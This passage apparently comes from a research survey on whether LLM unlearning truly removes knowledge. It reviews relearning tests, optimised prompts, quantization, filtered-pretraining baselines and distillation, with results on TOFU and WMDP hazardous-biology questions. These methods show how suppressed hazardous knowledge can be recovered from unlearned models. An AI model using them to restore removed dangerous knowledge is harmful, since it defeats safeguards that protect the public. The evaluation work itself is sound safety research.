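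Probes, the lens and patching share a more basic limit, because they examine activations, not weights. When Jang, Hossain and colleagues trained probes on the Zephyr model treated with RMU, they found no meaningful trace of the answers at any layer. Deeb and Roger's retraining results, from a different model, suggest that the knowledge remains, but the two findings are compatible. RMU scrambles the activations on unwanted topics, so the later layers no longer receive the input that would make them produce a fact. Their weights may still store the fact, but the activations on those questions contain nothing for a probe to find.

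## What retraining an unlearned model can show

A relearning test can find knowledge that appears in neither a model's replies nor its activations. The tester trains the unlearned model a little further and asks the old questions again. If the model now answers correctly, and the extra training could not have taught it the answers, they must still have been in the weights after the unlearning.

The second condition is the difficult one. If someone trains the model on an encyclopedia entry about the World Health Organization and it then answers 1948, that shows only that the model can learn. Training text that states none of the answers can also raise a test score, for instance by teaching the model the format of the questions or a pattern that makes guessing easier.

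### Recovery from loosely related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, trained unlearned models on text that was related to the knowledge meant to be removed but did not answer the test questions. In one experiment, using the TOFU benchmark about fictitious authors, the model completed a list of books by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti with "Le Petit Sultan" before unlearning and with "Tensor Law" after unlearning by gradient ascent. The researchers then trained it on questions that mentioned only another of his books, and it wrote "Le Petit Sultan" again. Because the author and his books are invented and the new training text did not include the title, the title was almost certainly still stored in the model's weights.

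In a similar experiment, a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books answered "Emily" instead of Hermione Granger. After training on excerpts that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger", it gave the right name again. In both experiments, relearning recovered more than 70% of the missing names or titles after light unlearning, but fewer after heavier unlearning. On TOFU, the success rate rose and then fell after about 40 steps of relearning.

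For hazardous biology and cybersecurity, Hu and colleagues retrained the unlearned model on paragraphs of general knowledge based on public articles. A language model rated the answers to 70 open questions on a scale from 1 to 10. In one version, gradient ascent lowered the average from 5.9 to 1.7, and relearning raised it to 5.2. This is weaker evidence than the book title because the unlearned model wrote broken fragments, so some of the gain may come from restored fluency. The rating model may also give a high score to a wrong answer that is fluent and on the right subject.

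To find out why related text works, Hu and colleagues trained a model on strings of common first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark". After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then trained it on strings that stopped at "Anthony" and counted how often it continued with "Mark".

| Amount of relearning | Pair appeared once in the original training | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
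|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| More | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| The most | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Unlearning had made both names less probable but had not removed the link between them, so once the model expected "Anthony" again, "Mark" also became more probable. When the pair had appeared only once, the original link was weak, and the same kind of relearning did not bring "Mark" back. This control case shows that relearning did not simply teach the model to write "Mark".

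*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Łucki and colleagues in which training on only five examples restored most of an unlearned model's accuracy. The model answered 64.4% of the WMDP biology questions correctly before unlearning with RMU and 29.9% afterward. Training on five examples from the retain set raised its accuracy to 62.4%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model's lead over guessing returned to 95% of its original size.

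### How a test can supply the answers

Further training is the most powerful of the usual tests. Feng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Che and colleagues suggesting that it tends to recover at least as much knowledge as adversarial prompts or probes do. But a tester who can freely change the weights can also add knowledge to them, and Feng and colleagues argue that many published tests don't rule this out.

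The first experiment used Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU, so its training data could not have included TOFU's fictitious authors. The researchers wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about these authors and trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on other questions from the set rose markedly. If an unlearned model improved in the same way, a tester might mistake the improvement for recovered knowledge.

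Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to accidental regularities in the data. The model may have learned to reply with a letter, or to tell right options from wrong ones by their style. Some of the gain may also have come more simply from facts in the training questions that helped with test questions about the same author. Feng and colleagues treat each question as being about a different person, but there are ten questions per author.

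In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) also found similar effects with the WMDP biology questions. They report that someone who always picks the longest option gets 46% of them right. They also trained models on documents in which another model had deliberately falsified the biology. This training often raised the models' scores, even though false documents can't teach true facts. The researchers suspect that it made the models more familiar with the subject and so better at exploiting shortcuts like picking the longest option.

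Five examples might teach a model to prefer long options, which would raise its score from 29.9% to about 46%. This possibility weakens the result with five examples but does not fully explain it, because the remaining 16 points would have to come from better shortcuts or real knowledge. Giving the same five examples to a model that had never learned the material would help to show which.

### Whether a prompt can contain the answers

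Feng and colleagues make a similar objection to optimised prompts. In Łucki and colleagues' study, software searched for a string of 100 tokens that made an unlearned model answer correctly when placed before a question. With this string, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions reached nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues compare the information needed for those answers with the information such a string can hold:

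answers: 1,300 questions × log₂ 4 bits × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

prompt: 100 tokens × log₂ 32,000 bits ≈ 1,500 bits

With the 32,000-token vocabulary assumed in the second line, each token can carry about 15 bits, so the prompt is long enough, in principle, to contain every answer the model got right.

The first line counts two bits for each correct answer, although guessing alone would get a quarter of the questions right. With four options and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, 55% accuracy requires only about 0.29 bits per question, by the formula for the information in one reply. The total is about 380 bits, so Feng and colleagues' case is stronger on this point than they claim.

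The second line is an upper limit. A prompt reaches it only if every possible string of tokens would lead the model to a different set of answers, which is unlikely. More importantly, a prompt that is long enough to hold all the answers doesn't necessarily contain them. The software optimised the prompt on fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits. The prompt could have picked up the other answers only from the original model, because the procedure also pushes the unlearned model's activations towards the original's. It does so only on the few chosen questions, which limits how much it could convey about the more than a thousand others.

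To support their objection, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them. They then optimised a prompt on that model, using seven questions, and gave it to the original Llama. Its accuracy on all the biology questions rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge. The prompt may instead have helped the model use what it already knew, or exploit shortcuts in the options. Optimising a second prompt on a model that had memorised scrambled answers would help distinguish these explanations. If that prompt raised accuracy as much, the gain could not come from injected answers.

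### Results that depend on the question format

With the optimised prompt, the unlearned model's accuracy was 53.9% when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but 26.3% when they checked the answers it wrote out, little better than without the prompt. Similarly, after further training, unlearned models tended to regain their original accuracy when judged by the probabilities of the letters, but not when judged by the probabilities of the full answers, especially after unlearning with NPO. Hu and colleagues also found that a model treated with RMU relearned multiple-choice answers easily, but they could not get it to relearn sentence completions.

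The result also depends on the format of the training text. Feng and colleagues compared a model that had unlearned biology through multiple-choice questions with one that had unlearned it through articles. They retrained each on questions and, separately, on articles. The models usually needed fewer examples to relearn when the retraining format matched the unlearning format. A tester who doesn't know how the developer carried out the unlearning may therefore choose the wrong format and underestimate how much knowledge remains.

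Feng and colleagues derive two principles from these results:

- **Minimal information injection:** a test should add as little information to the model as possible. They suggest that testers state a budget for the information that a prompt or further training may add.
- **Downstream task awareness:** a test should cover the ways in which people will use the model, including questions that it must answer in its own words.

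A strong result in only one format can still be enough to show that a model has the knowledge. If the model correctly picks out hundreds of facts that it could neither guess nor learn from the test, the knowledge is in its weights, even if it can't write the facts down. The low score for written answers then measures what an ordinary user would see.

### Tests that avoid the objection

A tester can choose facts that nobody could infer from the relearning text, such as "Le Petit Sultan" or the random birthdays in Deeb and Roger's test. The tester can also ask for a written name instead of a multiple-choice letter, which makes a lucky guess very unlikely.

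Another approach, quantization, changes the model without showing it any new text. It stores each weight with less precision, which adds no facts, so any answer that returned would have to come from the model. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, tried this with 12 unlearning methods on the WMDP biology questions. Quantization brought back little, and most of the affected models became worse at both hazardous and general questions. A positive result would be convincing, but a negative one is weak evidence because quantization also damages the model.

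When the relearning text does contain the missing knowledge, the tester can't draw a conclusion from the final score alone, but can compare how fast the unlearned model learns with how fast a model that never had the knowledge learns. Suppose an unlearned model reaches 70% on the founding years of 500 organisations after reading a few articles about them. If a model that never knew the years also reaches 70% after the same articles, the test gives no evidence that the unlearned model retained anything. If the other model reaches only 30%, the unlearned model had a head start, which suggests that it retained something.

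Lee and colleagues trained one small model on English and Korean text and a second only on English. They then trained the bilingual model, and a third network that began with random weights, to reproduce the English-only model's outputs until all three behaved almost identically. When they trained all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model improved much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same rate. The models had started with nearly the same outputs and trained on the same Korean text, so the head start must have come from what the bilingual model's weights still contained. The researchers found the same result when the lost skills were multiplication and division.

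### Models trained without the material

O'Brien and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on a full collection of documents and some on a filtered one. The simplest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list based on hazardous biology texts, about 8% to 9% of the total. The models trained on filtered documents did about as well on general benchmarks as those trained on the full collection.

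The researchers compared the filtered models with unfiltered models that had undergone circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that redirects a model's activations on unwanted material. They then trained both kinds on ordinary Wikipedia text. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their knowledge of hazardous biology, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The Wikipedia text therefore did not teach the answers, and the recovery is good evidence that circuit breaking had only suppressed the knowledge.

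The filtered models substantially resisted even training on hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what O'Brien and colleagues found for methods applied after training. They add that this is not a very large amount of training in absolute terms, and that good training material may be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing time.

The filtered models, which had never had the knowledge, also help to interpret low test scores. They did no better than guessing when the researchers scored each answer separately, without showing the other options. On multiple-choice questions, however, they scored higher than the models treated with circuit breaking, which could still recover the knowledge. The lower scores after circuit breaking therefore didn't mean that the knowledge had been removed more thoroughly.

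A filtered model is a reliable reference only if its filter is accurate. If the filter misses relevant documents, the model keeps some of the knowledge and relearns too quickly, which makes the unlearning look better than it is. A filter that also removes ordinary biology makes the model relearn too slowly, so the unlearning looks worse than it is. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered hazardous questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

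Filtering training data may also fail to remove a behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested versions of a model that other researchers had trained on text with toxic and harmful content filtered out. These versions did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require precise knowledge. If they are right, a filtered model is a better reference for lost facts than for lost behaviour.

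In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) show the need for a reference in a simpler setting. They tested image classifiers that had unlearned one class, such as a kind of animal. To make a classifier relearn the class without pictures, they generated random inputs for its last layer, picked those it classified with the least confidence, labelled them as the forgotten class, and adjusted only that layer. They then tested the classifier on real pictures.

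The relearning score combines how well the classifier recognises the forgotten class again with how well it still recognises the others. Several unlearning methods allowed substantial recovery, but only some allowed more recovery than was seen in a reference model retrained without the class. For the rest, the recovery is not evidence of leftover knowledge, because features learned from other classes can be enough to separate the missing one.

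### Copying the behaviour into a new network

Lee and colleagues' third network also suggests a way to unlearn. It started from random weights, was trained to copy the English-only model's behaviour, and never acquired the hidden Korean. Developers don't normally have such a model to copy, so the researchers tried an unlearned model instead. They suppressed the unwanted skill with an ordinary method, then trained a new network to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs. This technique is called distillation, and developers already use it to make cheaper models.

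The new networks relearned the lost skills much more slowly than the models they had copied, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. How well they resisted relearning depended on the quality of the initial unlearning. In the arithmetic experiment, unlearning with RMU left 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62% on addition and subtraction. Another method left 1.3% and 80% respectively, and the network that copied the resulting model resisted relearning better.

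Training a whole new network is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a compromise called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

When α is 0, the weights don't change. As α approaches 1, less of the old model remains, so relearning becomes harder but the repair takes longer. In the small experiments, the strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60% to 80% as much compute. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

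The results were less clear for an existing model with 2 billion parameters. UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge, but general knowledge scores fell by almost five points on average, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model with too little text, equal to 0.015% of its original training data.

Distillation can pass on only what the first model's outputs reveal. That is its advantage, but the outputs must not give the answer away. If an unlearned model always avoids 1948, for example, the new network could learn the same gap, which hints at the answer.

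### What predicts whether knowledge returns

Hu and colleagues found that related text brought back more than unrelated text, and a later benchmark seemed to confirm that the topic was decisive. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) showed that the sets of training text in that comparison differed in size, so models trained for more steps on some sets than others. When they gave every set the same number of steps and took the best result along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as descriptions of the characters.

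They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more. Using TOFU, they made a model unlearn ten authors and then tested whether it could give their full names. One relearning set had other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors in nearly the same words as the test. To measure how similar two sentences are, they used

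similarity = 1 − (number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one)

The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second. With all three unlearning methods tested, retraining on the second set brought back more names. After one long run of gradient ascent, retraining on the first set recovered no names, while retraining on the second restored names within a few steps. This is surprising because only the first set contained the missing names in its questions and answers.

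Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the wording the answers shared. They all began with nearly the same words, "The full name of the author", and unlearning lowered the probability of those words more than that of the names themselves. Retraining on the wording therefore brought the names back. When they reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the names no longer returned if unlearning had run for 50 or more steps.

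Form is only part of the explanation. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with first names, English women's names brought back the missing pair in 20% of cases, while English text that ended in "Anthony" did so in 100%. Still, a tester who tries only text on the same topic may miss knowledge that questions of the same form would reveal.

How much knowledge retraining brings back also depends on the unlearning method. Fan and colleagues divide 12 methods into those that push a model's outputs away from its original ones, such as NPO, those that scramble its activations, such as RMU, and those that train it to refuse. They retrained the unlearned models either on part of the forget set or on unrelated tasks such as mathematics. Training on the forget set generally brought back more knowledge. Without extra protection, the methods that push outputs away resisted this training best, but after training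 on unrelated tasks, NPO did worse than RMU on multiple-choice questions.

A developer who tests only one kind of training could therefore choose the wrong method for the other kind. NPO and its relatives appear to resist relearning, but Fan and colleagues found that these methods often damage a model's ability to write answers, and that damage alone may slow relearning. Training on part of the forget set may also teach the model some of the answers, so these rankings don't measure how much knowledge each method left behind.

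### Forgetting that cannot be reversed

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, distinguish two outcomes of a relearning test. (They are not the Xu and colleagues who developed ReLearn.) Forgetting is reversible if performance falls after unlearning and returns close to its original level after brief training. It is irreversible if performance stays low after that training. They add that irreversible forgetting is useful only if the loss is limited to the forget set, because otherwise the model is broken.

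In one experiment, a model received 100 removal requests in a row, with gentle or strong unlearning settings, and was then retrained. The table shows the percentage of words in the texts that the model predicted correctly. Before unlearning, it scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Method and setting | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned |
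|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, gentle | 16.8 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 65.2 |
| Random labels, gentle | 0.4 | 80.5 | 0.7 | 65.3 |
| NPO, strong | 37.8 | 57.0 | 37.9 | 45.6 |
| Gradient ascent, strong | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Random labels, strong | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 |

After unlearning with random labels, the model scores almost zero whether the unlearning was gentle or strong, but retraining restores its accuracy fully after gentle unlearning and hardly at all after strong unlearning. Accuracy right after unlearning therefore doesn't distinguish the two cases, but activations do. Where the model recovered, its activations had stayed close to the original ones or returned to them. In the irreversible cases, they had shifted across many layers and did not return. Xu and colleagues explain that a small change near the model's output can ruin its predictions even though the earlier layers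 still work.

None of the 24 combinations of method and setting in this experiment produced useful irreversible forgetting. Wherever the model's score on the forget set stayed well below its original level, its score on the retain set did too. After strong gradient ascent, the model could barely predict any text, so its failure to relearn does not show whether the method had removed the right knowledge.

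In the reversible cases, a high score after relearning may partly reflect new learning if the relearning text includes the forget set, as it does in some of Xu and colleagues' tests. They report that the activations also recovered after training on the retain set or on unrelated text, which is clearer evidence of suppression. If an unlearned model does not relearn, a tester can check for damage by teaching it unrelated new facts. If it learns those as quickly as the original model does, slow relearning of the forget set is better evidence that the knowledge has gone.
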